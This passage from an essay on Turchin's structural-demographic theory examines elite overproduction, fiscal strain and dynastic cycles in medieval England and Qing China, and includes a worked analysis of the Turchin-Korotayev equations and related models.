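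By about 1280, roughly three-quarters of the peasants in a large survey held 15 acres or less. *Medieval England* reconstructs the yearly budget of a household with 15 acres, a third of which lay fallow. The household harvested 10 quarters of grain and had to keep 2.5 for seed. Rent, tithe, taxes and other dues took the equivalent of 4.3 quarters, which left 3.2 for a family that needed 4. The calculation leaves out animals, gardens and paid work. These could have filled the gap in an ordinary year, but in a bad one the household had to borrow.

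The upper class prospered in the same century. The great landed families increased from about 160 to 200, and their average income rose from £200 to £670, more than doubling after inflation. Below them, knights and esquires increased from about 1,000 to 3,000, though the figure of 1,000 is partly a guess.

The general population stopped growing around 1300, but the number of landed families did not. Records of inheritance cover some 8,000 people who held land directly from the king. Births and deaths alone would have increased their numbers by another 40 percent between 1300 and 1350. Some will have left this class and others will have joined it, so the true figure is uncertain. Still, there were probably more lords living off fewer peasants just before the Black Death reached England in 1348.

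Plague and its after-effects reduced the population by 40 to 50 percent by 1377, and the survivors lived much better. Rural real wages more than tripled between the 1310s and the 1430s. At Sedgeford in Norfolk, bread fell from 49 percent of the value of harvest workers' food in 1274 to 14 percent in 1387, while meat rose from 7 percent to 30 percent.

Politics still became more violent. Turchin counts 0.78 revolts, civil wars and similar events per decade between 1151 and 1315, when the population was mostly growing, and 2.53 between 1316 and 1485. The fighting also became deadlier. Until the early fourteenth century, victors seldom killed defeated nobles in cold blood. Between 1327 and 1485, four deposed kings died in custody, at least some of them murdered, and another king died in battle.

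The number of noble families fell slowly. Families that had ever received a summons to Parliament numbered 147 in 1350, 73 in 1425 and 61 in 1500. In the worst quarter-century, from 1400 to 1425, about 35 percent of these families died out. The crown also admitted fewer replacements, summoning 60 new families between 1300 and 1325 but only 11 between 1400 and 1425. The general population began to recover around 1480, when the next cycle started.

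Plague is the main difficulty with the English case. One estimate puts the population decline between 1292 and 1317 at only about 0.14 percent a year, and nobody knows how far the population would have fallen without the disease. Turchin argues that disorder and migration make epidemics more likely, which may explain some local outbreaks. But the Black Death killed on a similar scale in many countries, whatever phase of the cycle they were in, so the English figures support the theory best up to 1348.

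They also support it over the simpler theory of Thomas Malthus, in which population outgrows food until famine or disease cuts it back. If crowding had caused the disorder, the loss of almost half the population should have ended it within a generation, but it continued for more than a century. Repeated plague outbreaks can explain why the population stayed low, but not why the nobles kept fighting.

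### What counts as elite overproduction

The page *Structural-Demographic Theory* on Turchin's website defines elite overproduction as having more elites and elite aspirants than society can provide positions for. The aspirants include newly rich commoners, people whose education has led them to expect high office, and younger sons who are about to lose their family's rank. Aspirants who fail and turn against the established order are called counter-elites. A position may be an office or an income large enough to support the rank. Turchin's measure covers both by comparing average elite income with income per head in the whole economy, and the number of elites with the number of government posts.

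Almost every society overproduces elites in the literal sense that more people want high office than can have it, so the useful measure is the ratio of aspirants to positions and how it changes. Suppose that 1,500 men compete for 1,000 posts, leaving 500 disappointed. If the number of aspirants doubles and the number of posts stays the same, 2,000 are disappointed, four times as many as before.

Slate Star Codex raises the question of why elite positions wouldn't grow with the population, since twice as many peasants could support twice as many barons, and collects several answers. There is only one king, however many subjects he has, and the amount of land is fixed. Nobles eat better than peasants, so more of their children survive, and famine and plague kill peasants first. Expectations also rise, so an estate that satisfied a knight may not satisfy his grandson. Turchin's own measure of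 elite overproduction, however, lets government posts grow with the population. It rises when the elite grows faster than everyone else or becomes poorer, or when the government employs a smaller share of the people.

Elite overproduction and inequality are different. In *Cliodynamics of End Times* (2024), a Hoover Institution interview with the historian Niall Ferguson, Turchin describes inequality as a sign of trouble but not its driving force. Overproduction and inequality usually grow together, because low wages both widen the gap between rich and poor and allow the rich to multiply. But inequality could be high without overproduction if a few great families owned nearly everything and had just enough heirs to replace themselves. After the Black Death, inequality fell in England as labourers gained on their landlords, yet there were still too many nobles for the smaller number of tenants.

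Elite overproduction is distinct from population growth. In England between 1300 and 1350, the ratio of lords to peasants was still rising even though the population had stopped growing.

A large educated class is a closer match, but education matters only if it leads people to expect positions that don't exist. Thirteenth-century England had 9,000 to 10,000 parishes and, on the lowest estimate, 40,000 parish clergy. If all of them had hoped for their own parish, at least three-quarters would have been disappointed. But many were probably content to assist a priest or say masses for a fee. The number of educated people is therefore an upper limit on how many of them are aspirants, and often a poor guide to the actual number.

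Three kinds of case show what the definition includes.

Elites are overproduced only when aspirants outnumber positions, so 3,000 people competing for 3,000 positions is not overproduction. Ferguson suggested to Turchin that China, with its many unemployed graduates, might be worse off than the United States. Turchin answered that fewer young Chinese were entering the labour market each year while the economy was still creating new positions. He considered graduate unemployment a worrying sign, but thought it would have to build up over a decade or several before it threatened stability. Conquest or economic growth can pay for new positions, but a government that simply hires its disappointed graduates removes the surplus of elites by increasing its own wage bill.

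Elite overproduction can worsen even while the elite is shrinking, if positions disappear faster. This may be the best way to reconcile the theory with the Wars of the Roses. By 1436 England had only about 70 magnates, down from 200 in 1300, and their average real income was about 30 percent higher. The surplus at the very top seemed to have gone some twenty years before the wars began. Between 1450 and 1453, however, England lost Normandy and Gascony, and with them the estates, garrisons and commands that had supported many of its nobles. If this loss was the decisive change, the shortage of positions had an external cause, a foreign defeat. King Henry VI was also unfit to rule, which would have encouraged factions in any phase of a cycle.

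**Elites with many wives.** Where rich men have several wives or concubines, the elite can grow much faster. The inheritance records suggest that England's landed families grew by a factor of 2.67 in the century after 1250, or about 37 percent per generation. If every man left three surviving sons, the elite would triple in one generation. Ibn Khaldun, a fourteenth-century North African historian, described dynasties that rose and fell in about a hundred years. Turchin and Nefedov attribute these shorter cycles to polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women.

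The arithmetic is sound, but polygyny cannot be enough by itself. Chinese officials and emperors also had concubines, yet several Chinese dynasties lasted far longer than a hundred years. The difference probably depends on whether every son can claim his father's rank. A North African ruler's sons could all hope to rule, whereas a Chinese official's sons, at least from the Song onwards, generally had to pass examinations, and most failed. The Ming princes were an exception because they inherited their rank, and their stipends weighed heavily on the treasury.

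Elites under pressure often stop admitting newcomers. The old patrician families of early Rome shut out rich plebeians, who organised against them in a long struggle. In 1297 Venice began to restrict its Great Council to established families. Turchin gives both as examples of how exclusion creates counter-elites. But the Venetian republic lasted another five hundred years, surviving a conspiracy by nobles in 1310, so an elite can sometimes keep newcomers out and stay in power.

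### Why the treasury falls behind

Fiscal strain means the state's spending needs grow faster than the revenue it can collect. Even a rich state can suffer from it if its commitments grow quickly enough.

Population growth helps the treasury at first, because each new farm pays tax. Later, the best land is in use, and an additional family may produce little more than it eats. The taxable surplus then stops growing, and can even shrink, while the population is still increasing. Spending keeps rising, because the state has more people to police and govern and must feed and equip its soldiers at higher prices. The army is usually the largest expense and the most dangerous to cut.

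The elite also takes much of the surplus before the state can. In the English household budget for about 1300, the lord took 38 percent of what the family produced, the church 12 percent and the crown 2 percent. The king could hardly take more from the peasants without taking it from their lords, whose cooperation he needed to collect anything. In China, privileged families similarly limited the state's revenue through exemptions and false registers. Poorer members of the elite also push up state spending by pressing for government jobs.

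Many old revenues were fixed sums, so they bought less as prices rose. Goldstone found that this was the main financial trouble of the early Stuart kings of England. They were short of money more because land taxes and parliamentary grants lagged behind prices than because they overspent. To make up the difference, they looked for ways to tax the elite without Parliament's consent, which helped turn a budget problem into a constitutional one.

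Distance makes matters worse in large empires. Tuan-Hwee Sng, who co-wrote *Unified China and Divided Europe*, developed this argument in a 2014 article on the Qing. An emperor cannot watch all his tax collectors, and the more territory and people he rules, the less closely he can watch them. The collectors take money for themselves on top of the official tax. Since taxpayers care about the total they pay rather than who keeps it, the emperor has to keep the official tax low enough that the theft doesn't push the total to the point of revolt.

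For example, suppose a household will revolt if it must pay more than 10 ounces of silver. If collectors steal 4, the emperor can safely demand 6. If the empire grows and supervision weakens until they steal 6, he has to reduce his demand to 4. The household is no better off, the collectors are richer and the treasury has lost a third of its income. A low official tax can therefore be a sign of weak control, which would help explain why the Qing state took so small a share of the economy. Conquest removes a unified empire's rivals, but it also weakens the empire internally by increasing the distance between the ruler and his collectors.

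Medieval England fits the fiscal part of the theory less well than the rest. The crown's own lands supplied 60 percent of its revenue in 1086, about 20 percent around 1300 and 5 percent under Edward III (1327–1377). This weakened the crown, but the timing doesn't match the theory. Real revenue was already falling for most of the thirteenth century, when the theory predicts that a growing population would strengthen the state. New taxes then raised revenue under Edward I and again under Edward III, and tax revenue peaked in the late fourteenth century, in the middle of the crisis phase. Historians have heavily criticised the thirteenth-century revenue series, so the early decline may be partly an error. The later recovery is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that a capable king with a war to fight could still persuade his elite to pay.

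### Three pressures and a spark

A government can usually survive any one of these pressures alone. In 1381 English peasants and townspeople rose in large numbers and entered London, but no great noble led them and the government crushed the revolt within weeks. In 1326 and 1327 Queen Isabella and her ally Roger Mortimer overthrew Edward II, but this conflict within the elite replaced the king without destroying the state. A government that is merely short of money can bargain with its elite for new taxes, as Edward III did.

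The three pressures are dangerous together because each removes a defence against the others. Hungry people need leaders and money, which counter-elites can supply, and counter-elites find followers more easily when wages are low. A loyal army could still defeat both, but a bankrupt government may not have one. Goldstone therefore multiplied the three pressures in his political stress index instead of adding them, so that the index stays low if any one is close to zero.

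England around 1640 had all three. Charles I could not pay for his government from his ordinary revenue. The elite split so deeply that members of the same family fought on opposite sides. The Irish and farmers in the Lincolnshire Fens revolted, while apprentices and small farmers elsewhere supported Parliament against the king. Goldstone argues that disputes over religion or the constitution cannot alone explain why the revolts were so varied, or why the two sides did not divide neatly by class or region. Religion still mattered, since the Scots rebelled against a prayer book. In his account, such disputes were more explosive because so many people already had other reasons to take sides.

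The Wars of the Roses are harder to fit to the rule. When they began in 1455, English real wages were near their medieval peak, so popular hardship should have been low, and with it the product of the three pressures. The most natural explanation is that a state breaks down the first time only under all three pressures, but a surplus of armed nobles alone can keep the disorder going. Turchin's account of the depression phase implies something similar, because the violence stops only when the surplus of elites has gone. This weaker claim fits the evidence better than the general rule does.

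Goldstone and Turchin both separate slow pressures from the triggers of particular revolts, and they compare a revolution to an earthquake. Strain builds up along a fault for many years until a small slip releases it. Thousands of similar slips don't cause a large earthquake, so geologists can say that one is becoming more likely but not on which day it will happen. In politics, the trigger may be a bad harvest, a lost battle or a foolish decision. Shortly before 1789, an assembly of French notables rejected the king's plan to repair the budget because its members wanted to protect their privileges. They did not intend to start the revolution in which many of them would be executed. If the country had been solvent and its elite contented, the same vote would have led only to a few more years of argument about taxes.

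This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. A supporter can explain a revolt by saying that the pressure was high, and the absence of one by saying that there was no trigger. To prevent this, researchers must measure the pressures separately from the revolt they are supposed to explain, preferably before it happens.

### Why recovery is harder to predict

Societies tend to enter crises in similar ways because the pressures reinforce one another. Cheap labour enriches the elite and helps it grow, a larger elite demands more from the state, and a poorer state is less able to keep order. The timing of the collapse can vary, since better farming methods, a more favourable climate or newly conquered land can delay it by decades. But most of these processes push in the same direction for a long time without anyone planning it.

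How the crisis ends depends on what happens to the surplus elites. They may kill one another or lose status over generations. A conqueror may dispossess them in a few years, or a successful foreign war may provide them with estates elsewhere. Rulers have also sometimes agreed on reforms in time. A few leaders and battles affect which of these happens much more than they affect the slow growth of a population. A settlement may also fail, leaving the next king to try again.

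The dates in *Secular Cycles* fit this difference. Across the eight cases, each cycle's integrative phases last 105 to 285 years in total, with the longest less than three times the shortest. The disintegrative phases last 17 to 170 years, a tenfold range. The shortest is the Russian crisis of 1905 to 1922, which some historians would end later. Without the cycle that ended in that crisis, the ranges are 105 to 220 years for integrative phases and 50 to 170 for disintegrative ones, so the difference is smaller but remains. China's record is similar. The Tang, Ming and Qing lasted about equally long, but the periods of division between dynasties ranged from almost nothing to 273 years.

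## The cycle in equations

Writing a story of growing populations and indebted states as equations can reveal that it need not repeat, even if it seems bound to when told in words. The modeller has to specify how fast each quantity changes and what happens after the collapse. In some versions, the society then settles into a steady state.

### Population, treasury and war

Turchin and Korotayev model a farming empire with three changing quantities: the population N, the state's accumulated resources S (in grain, for example), and the intensity of internal warfare W. They start from the economist David Ricardo's law of diminishing returns. As more people work the same land, each produces less beyond what they eat. This surplus per head falls in a straight line as the population grows, and reaches zero at a ceiling K. Population growth is proportional to the surplus per head, and the state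 takes a fixed share of the surplus in tax. The equations are:

- dN/dt = r₀N(1 − N/K) − δNW
- dS/dt = ρ₀N(1 − N/K) − βN
- dW/dt = aN² − bW − αS
- K = kₘₐₓ − cW

Here dN/dt means the change in N per year, and likewise for S and W. None of the three can fall below zero.

The population grows quickly while land is plentiful and stops growing at the ceiling. War kills a share of it each year (δNW). The treasury gains tax on the surplus and loses the state's spending (βN), which rises in proportion to the population. War also lowers the ceiling, because frightened peasants abandon exposed fields and nobody repairs the canals.

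The warfare equation has three terms. The first represents new violence and grows with N², on the assumption that each person meets others at a rate proportional to N and some of those meetings turn violent. Turchin calls this a very crude analogy, but other formulas gave the same general behaviour. The second, bW, makes violence die down gradually, because people take time to forgive. The third, αS, represents the state's power to suppress violence.

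These equations don't include elites, so a cycle of this kind can occur without elite overproduction. Turchin and Korotayev report that models with separate social classes also oscillate.

### One round with numbers

Neither of the original papers gave a value for c. Niemeyer and Niemeyer (2015) obtained it from Turchin and published the full set of values in *Generating Upward Sweeps in Population Using the Turchin-Korotayev Model*.

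| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r₀ | Population growth per year when land is plentiful | 0.015 |
| ρ₀ | Tax per head when land is plentiful | 1 |
| β | State spending per head | 0.25 |
| kₘₐₓ | Largest population the land can feed in peacetime | 3 |
| c | How much war lowers that ceiling | 2 |
| δ | Deaths caused by war | 0.1 |
| a | How readily crowding leads to violence | 0.01 |
| b | How fast violence dies down | 0.05 |
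| α | How strongly state resources suppress violence | 0.1 |

The units are arbitrary. If one unit of population stands for 20 million people, the land can feed 60 million. Solving the equations numerically with these values gives the following cycle, with approximate figures.

| Stage | Year | Population | Revenue per year | Spending per year | Treasury | Warfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth begins | 0 | 1.1 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 2 | 0 |
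| Revenue peaks | 35 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 17 | 0 |
| Revenue only covers spending | 110 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 32 | 0 |
| Treasury runs out | 215 | 2.8 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0 | Starting |
| War at its worst | 230 | 1.7 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Growth begins again | 240 | 1.1 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 2 | 0 |

Revenue starts to fall after only 35 years, when the loss of surplus per head outweighs the gain in taxpayers. The state still saves money every year until the population reaches 2.25, three-quarters of the ceiling, when its savings peak. The population keeps growing, and the state covers its deficits from savings for another century. By the time the savings run out, it is spending about four times what it collects.

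Without money the state cannot suppress violence. In the worst years, war kills about 5 percent of the population a year and cuts the number of people the land can feed by a third. Eventually the population falls so far that the survivors again produce a good surplus, which lets the state rebuild its treasury and end the war. By then the population has fallen by more than half, and the cycle starts again.

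The length of the cycle depends heavily on the growth rate. The same calculation gives roughly 350 years if the population can grow by 1 percent a year and 190 if it can grow by 2 percent. Turchin's figure for growth rates of 1 to 2 percent is about 200 years, which matches the calculation only near 2 percent. Turchin and Korotayev allow for cycles of one to three centuries.

The treasury is a weak point of the model because at its peak it holds enough to pay for more than fifty years of spending, which is hard to imagine in any real empire. If it could hold only one year's spending, it would run out about 13 years after the first deficit instead of a century after it, and the whole cycle would last roughly 130 years. The long period therefore depends heavily on an unrealistically large treasury. A defender of the model could interpret S more broadly, as the loyalty, fortifications and working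 institutions that a state builds up in good times, but these are much harder to measure than grain.

The crisis is also too short. It lasts about 25 years and recovery follows at once, whereas the disintegrative phases in *Secular Cycles* lasted up to 170 years. Adding elites to the equations would matter most here, because a surplus of nobles who go on fighting could explain the difference.

### Why the balance does not hold

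These equations have a balance point, at which all three quantities could stay constant forever. Niemeyer and Niemeyer calculate that it lies at a population of 2.19, a treasury of 0.46 and a warfare level of 0.0375. A country at this point would be fairly crowded, with less than a year's spending in reserve and a little constant violence, just enough to stop the population growing.

To find out whether a society could stay there, they work out how a small change in each quantity would affect the growth of all three. The answers form a table called the Jacobian matrix, whose three eigenvalues show whether small disturbances shrink or grow. A negative eigenvalue means a disturbance dies away. For a pair of complex eigenvalues, the real part gives the rate of growth or decay, and the imaginary part means the society swings around the balance point.

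The eigenvalues are about −0.41 and 0.17 ± 0.10i. Since 0.17 is positive, most small disturbances grow, doubling in about four years. A good harvest or a small revolt would be enough to set off widening swings. The swings stop widening because the treasury can't fall below zero and the population can't outgrow its food for long. In the numerical solution, the society ends up repeating the same loop, called a limit cycle.

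This analysis covers one set of values. Turchin reports that with other values the swings shrink until the society reaches a steady state, so the theory does not always produce a cycle.

### Farmers, bandits and rulers

In Turchin and Korotayev's equations, people make no choices and instead multiply, pay taxes and fight at fixed rates. An earlier model by the economist Dan Usher, in *The Dynastic Cycle and the Stationary State* (1989), divides society into farmers, bandits and rulers. The rulers tax the farmers and hunt the bandits for their own benefit.

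As the population grows, farmers become poorer and there is less surplus for each ruler. Suppose a soldier needs 20 sacks of grain a year. A thousand farmers with five spare sacks each can support 250 soldiers, but with one spare sack each, only 50. In Usher's working paper of the same title (1986), despotism collapses into anarchy when income per head is too small to support a ruling class. Many people then die in the fighting, which slows or reverses population growth.

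Usher's model can lead to either a permanent despotism or a cycle. The despotism is permanent if poverty stops population growth while the surplus can still keep the rulers content. If the surplus runs short first, the rulers turn to banditry and a cycle begins. Turchin and Korotayev in effect assume the second outcome. In their equations, the peacetime population stops growing only when the surplus reaches zero, and the state starts running a deficit well before then. If families married late enough to hold the population at 2.1, below the 2.25 at which deficits begin, the state would never go bankrupt.

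*Dynastic cycle* (Saeed and Pavlov, 2006) describes a later version of Usher's idea by Feichtinger and Novak, in which bandits decide how hard to rob and rulers decide how hard to police, each planning ahead to get the most over time. The model still cycles, so order can break down repeatedly even when rulers are neither stupid nor short-sighted. Each side can plan well for itself and still help produce a result that harms both.

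Gross and Feudel (2006), in *Generalized models as a universal approach to the analysis of nonlinear dynamical systems*, study a general form of the farmers, bandits and rulers model. With X for farmers, Y for bandits and Z for rulers, it is:

- dX/dt = G(X) − C(X, Y) − T(X, Z)
- dY/dt = ηC(X, Y) − L(Y, Z) − M(Y)
- dZ/dt = νC(X, Y) − R(Z)

G is the growth that farm production allows, after subtracting natural deaths. C is the farmers' loss to crime and T is their loss to taxes. L is the number of bandits the rulers remove, and M and R are the numbers of bandits and rulers who die or retire. The constants η and ν set how many new bandits and rulers a given amount of crime produces. Crime creates more bandits because it is profitable, and more rulers because frightened farmers are more willing to support them.

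Gross and Feudel leave the exact shape of these functions open, so their results do not depend on a particular choice of formula. They find that stability depends mainly on how much farm production rises when the number of farmers rises by 1 percent. Production also rises by about 1 percent if there is good empty land, but hardly at all if the land is full. Dynasties are stable when land is scarce. As land becomes more available, the model can reach a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state becomes unstable and a cycle appears. The share of bandits who are caught and the share of farmers' losses that comes from crime rather than tax have little effect on stability.

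This is nearly the reverse of Turchin and Korotayev's result, in which the shortage of land ruins the state. The models differ in how quickly the shortage acts. In Gross and Feudel's model, scarce land immediately holds the number of farmers steady, as a fixed number of territories does for some animals, so the farmers cannot rebound strongly enough to feed a new wave of bandits. In Turchin and Korotayev's, the state has savings and rising costs, so the same shortage can weaken it for a century before the effects are visible. Population pressure alone therefore does not determine whether a society will cycle.

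Gross and Feudel also show that this kind of model can produce irregular or even chaotic behaviour, so a purely internal cause need not bring dynasties down at regular intervals. The theory is therefore compatible with the great variation in how long real dynasties lasted, but this flexibility also makes it harder to test.

Chu and Lee (1994), in *Famine, Revolt, and the Dynastic Cycle*, apply the same three classes to Chinese population history. They argue that most of China's great population declines came from internal wars, often started by famine or crowding. A model that tracks only age and population density misses this because it leaves out people's occupations. Two provinces of equal size can have very different futures if a tenth of the peasants in one have become bandits. Chu and Lee report statistical support for their model from Chinese data.

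The models explain different things. Turchin and Korotayev explain how a state can look its strongest just as it begins to fail. The farmers, bandits and rulers equations cannot show this because they do not include a treasury. Usher explains why rulers might abandon order, and why some crowded societies stay stable. Chu and Lee add famine, which can turn slow pressure into sudden revolt.

### Changing one assumption at a time

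With no limit on the food supply, Turchin and Korotayev's state would always collect 1 unit per head and spend 0.25, so it would never go bankrupt. A single improvement in farming would not prevent bankruptcy, because deficits begin when the population reaches three-quarters of its ceiling, wherever the ceiling is. When Niemeyer and Niemeyer raised the ceiling from 3 to 5 and then to 7, the population grew dramatically, but the level at which deficits begin also rose, to 3.75 and then 5.25.

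At three-quarters of the ceiling, the population grows by only 0.375 percent a year. If the food supply steadily grew faster than that, the population would never catch up and the deficits would never start. Imperial China's food supply appears to have grown more slowly, since the country's population grew only about sevenfold between its Han peak of 50 to 60 million and the 400 million of the nineteenth century, or about 0.1 percent a year on average. An industrial economy's food supply would easily grow faster than 0.375 percent a year.

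The crisis would come even if the number of people who live off the state stopped growing. Suppose the government froze its spending at 0.375 a year, the level it reaches when the population is 1.5. Deficits would then begin at a population of 2.56 instead of 2.25, about 44 years later. When the population is near the ceiling, farmers eat almost everything they grow, and the loss of the surplus is enough to cause the crisis. Growing numbers of soldiers, officials and noble pensioners bring it forward.

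The state's dependence on the surplus matters more. If it could collect 0.3 per head regardless of the harvest, revenue would always exceed spending. But farmers would have to go hungry to pay part of it, and few governments could enforce that for long. A state that cut its spending as fast as its revenue fell would also avoid bankruptcy. The equations handle this case badly because in them only savings suppress violence, so a state that spent its whole revenue on soldiers and saved nothing would get no protection from them.

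Turchin and Korotayev also model stateless societies, where the cycle dies out. Small groups meet while looking for food, some meetings lead to fights, and revenge keeps the fighting going. War and population still rise and fall, but the swings shrink until both reach a steady level, whatever the model's parameter values. A state keeps the cycle going because it suppresses violence almost completely for two centuries, and the violence returns all at once when the state fails. Turchin and Korotayev add that outside shocks could sustain the smaller swings in stateless societies, so it may be hard to tell a lasting cycle from one that droughts and invasions keep restarting.

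The cycle also needs some delay. A food limit that acts at once gives only the standard logistic equation, in which the population levels off. Nefedov's *Model of Demographic Cycles in a Traditional Society* (2004) objects that this equation leaves out overshoot, in which the population outgrows the land and deaths rise suddenly. But overshoot also requires some delay, because the population must be able to pass the limit before deaths rise.

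In Turchin and Korotayev's model, the state's savings delay the collapse, and the slow decline of violence delays the recovery. With b at 0.05, fighting would take about 14 years to halve if nobody renewed it and no state suppressed it. About 17 years into the war, when the population is near 1.5, the state's revenue first exceeds its spending, but the fighting continues for another eight years or so and reduces the population to 1.1. The population then needs about 35 years of peace to recover from that last loss.

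Saeed and Pavlov's model has no births. People only move between farming, banditry and soldiering on a fixed amount of land. The model starts in balance with 100 farmers, 10 bandits and 10 soldiers, and then five people are added. If the newcomers are soldiers, they first drive bandits back to farming. Taxes cannot support the larger army, so some soldiers return to farming as well. The remaining bandits now have richer victims and fewer competitors, so banditry becomes attractive again. The society ends in a new steady state with a smaller share of farmers, and this state is the same whichever group the five people joined. A later version, summarised in *Economic Origins of the Sicilian Mafia* (2023), goes through several rounds of anarchy and tyranny before it settles.

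A dynastic pattern can also arise without a self-sustaining cycle. *A Dynamic Model of Taxation, Corruption, and Public Investment in the Dynastic Cycle* (Chan and Laffargue, 2016) reproduces the typical course of Chinese dynasties with random shocks to the emperor's authority. Since models with such different causes can produce similar histories, reproducing the dynastic cycle is weak evidence for any one model.

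### Collapse without population growth

Two recent models leave out population growth. *Circulation of Elites in an Adaptive Network Model* (Jochim and Bornholdt, 2025) simulates 10,000 members of an upper class. Each has a political allegiance, and links between them show who depends on whom. When the computer picks a member whose patron has a different allegiance, the patron removes that member and installs a follower. If they agree, the patron gains another dependant. Occasionally a member adopts an entirely new allegiance, and random new links form, so even a minor figure may become able to ruin a powerful one.

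The number of people never changes, and the spread of power among them stays roughly constant, so no surplus of elites builds up. One faction still dominates for long periods and then collapses. When new allegiances are rare, another faction takes over after a fairly typical interval. When they are more common, long periods of disunity can follow a collapse, and above a certain rate no faction ever gains a lasting majority. The ruling faction usually loses ground among the ten most powerful members before it does in the upper class as a whole.

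*Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (Jochim and Bornholdt, 2026) uses even simpler rules. On a grid of 2,500 people, each person holds one opinion. A person may copy a neighbour, and is more likely to do so if the neighbour's opinion is already common, but never returns to an opinion they held before. Each round, one person adopts a completely new opinion. These defections slowly reduce the number of people who hold the dominant opinion, until a rival is large enough to spread quickly and replace it. These takeovers recur without any careful choice of parameter values. They happen less often in larger populations and more often when each person has more neighbours.

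The model's cycle depends largely on the ban on old opinions, which prevents a fading regime from winning back its supporters. Real regimes sometimes do recover, as in China, where the Han family regained the throne after a usurper had taken it. A takeover in the model also always succeeds once it peaks, while many real revolts fail.

*Apparent strength conceals instability in a model for the collapse of historical states* (2013) describes a game-theory model with a similar result. In the model, political inequality between factions builds up until the state suddenly collapses, and outside stress makes unrest more likely.

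Together these models show that collapse and turnover among elites do not logically require population growth, though not that real empires fell without it. Jochim and Bornholdt's models have no harvest, army or treasury, so they can't explain bankruptcy or a fall in population. Their rounds have no fixed length in years, so they give no reason to expect cycles of two or three centuries.

### Conditions for a cycle

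Jochim and Bornholdt's models need only a slow supply of new factions or ideas and an advantage for those that are already strong. The models in which a state lives off its farmers need more:

1. The population keeps growing after the surplus has become too small to support the state. Usher's permanent despotism fails this condition.
2. The food supply grows too slowly to prevent the shortage. Gross and Feudel's model is an exception, because plentiful land makes it more likely to cycle.
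3. The state cannot cut its costs as fast as its revenue falls.
4. Peace depends on the state's ability to pay for it.
5. Something delays the response, such as savings that postpone bankruptcy or violence that outlasts its causes.
6. The collapse reduces the population enough to restore the surplus, and someone is still able to tax it.

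## The fall of the Qing as a measured test

China's last dynasty left enough records of land, examinations and public money to measure all three pressures in structural-demographic theory. *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* (Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) combines them into Goldstone's political stress index and compares it with the record of revolts. Turchin is one of the seven authors, so the test is not independent of the theory's proponents.

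The Qing took Beijing in 1644 and put down the last large revolt of the conquest period in 1681. About a century of peace followed, during which the court came to rule more than twice the territory of the Ming. The White Lotus rebellion (1794–1804) was the first of several very large uprisings on the mainland. The worst was the Taiping Rebellion (1850–1864), which killed more than 20 million people. The dynasty outlived it by almost half a century. In October 1911 an uprising in Wuchang spread across the country, and four months later the last emperor abdicated.

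### Measuring the three pressures

Most people in Qing China farmed, so Orlandi and colleagues measure popular hardship by the number of people per unit of farmland. The population grew from about 125 million in 1700 to over 400 million in 1850. Maize and sweet potatoes helped feed the growing population, but farmland expanded much more slowly. Land per head fell from 7.87 *mu* to 2.78 (from about half a hectare to a sixth of one). Real wages followed a similar course, and using them instead of land did not substantially change the results.

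Height is a less helpful measure because it declined too late to explain the Taiping Rebellion. Records of Chinese labourers in Australian prisons give an average of 164 centimetres for 1810–50 and less than 162 by the end of the century.

Orlandi and colleagues measure competition within the elite by dividing the population by the number of *jinshi* degrees the state awarded each year. The *jinshi* was the highest civil service examination degree, and a man had to pass local, provincial and metropolitan examinations to earn it. The pass rate at the metropolitan examination fell from 6.2 percent in 1691 (154 of 2,500 candidates) to 3.5 percent in 1850 (209 of 6,000). At the provincial examination in Beijing, it fell from 4.6 percent in 1654 to 1.8 percent in 1874.

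Rich families could also buy a degree. The table shows how officials had qualified. The last column is the number of officials multiplied by the share who had passed examinations.

| Year | Officials | Qualified by examination | Qualified by purchase | Posts held by men who had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1764 | 2,071 | 73.0% | 22.4% | about 1,510 |
| 1840 | 1,949 | 65.7% | 29.3% | about 1,280 |
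| 1871 | 1,790 | 43.8% | 51.2% | about 780 |
| 1895 | 1,975 | 47.9% | 49.4% | about 950 |

Men who had passed examinations lost almost half of their posts in a century. Most of the loss came after 1840, and much of it probably followed from the Taiping war, when the court sold degrees to pay its troops. The loss is therefore better evidence of the war's effect on the elite than of its causes.

The third pressure, fiscal strain, is the state's deficit divided by its revenue. From 1681 to 1840 the court generally collected more than it spent, although it paid about 53 million taels to defeat the White Lotus rebels (a tael was roughly 37 grams of silver). The Taiping war cost more than 290 million taels, and the court was fighting other large rebellions at the same time. It then spent 70 to 80 million on an expedition to Xinjiang and about 30 million on a war with France, and it owed indemnities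 to the foreign powers that had defeated it.

The Qing kept the land tax low, partly out of tradition and perhaps, as Sng argues, because the emperor could not supervise his collectors. Selling degrees was easier than raising taxes, and the court sold more than 315,000 degrees between 1820 and 1850. Each sale brought in silver but also gave another man a claim to office, so relieving fiscal strain this way increased competition within the elite.

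### What multiplication does

Let N be the population, A the area of farmland, J the number of *jinshi* degrees per year, E state spending and R revenue. The political stress index is then:

PSI = (N/A) × (N/J) × (E − R)/R

If each of the three pressures is set at 1 around 1700, then by 1850, on the figures above, people per unit of farmland had reached 2.8 and people per top degree 2.4. If the deficit had also doubled, from 5 to 10 percent of revenue, these three moderate increases would multiply to an index of 2.8 × 2.4 × 2, or about 13, although the average of the three pressures would be only 2.4.

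The doubled deficit in this example is invented, because the Qing treasury was in surplus in the eighteenth century. Orlandi and colleagues count a surplus as a negative number, so the index can fall when life gets harder for farmers and candidates. With a surplus of 10 percent of revenue, and hardship and elite competition each at 1, the index is −0.1. If both pressures double, it falls to −0.4.

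The methods section describes no adjustment for this. If the team made none, then for most of the years between 1681 and 1840 the index fell whenever land or degrees became scarcer, when it should have risen, and it rose above zero only because the treasury went into deficit. Dividing spending by revenue would avoid the problem, since the ratio is always positive, but it would also give the treasury much less influence on the index. A change from a 10 percent surplus to a 20 percent deficit would raise the fiscal factor only from 0.9 to 1.2, and population growth would then account for most of the rise in the index.

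The White Lotus rebellion fits the index poorly under either method. This huge revolt broke out while the court still had a surplus, when the product of the three pressures should have been low. Its outcome fits the theory better, since a solvent government could afford a long campaign and won.

### Twenty-eight decades

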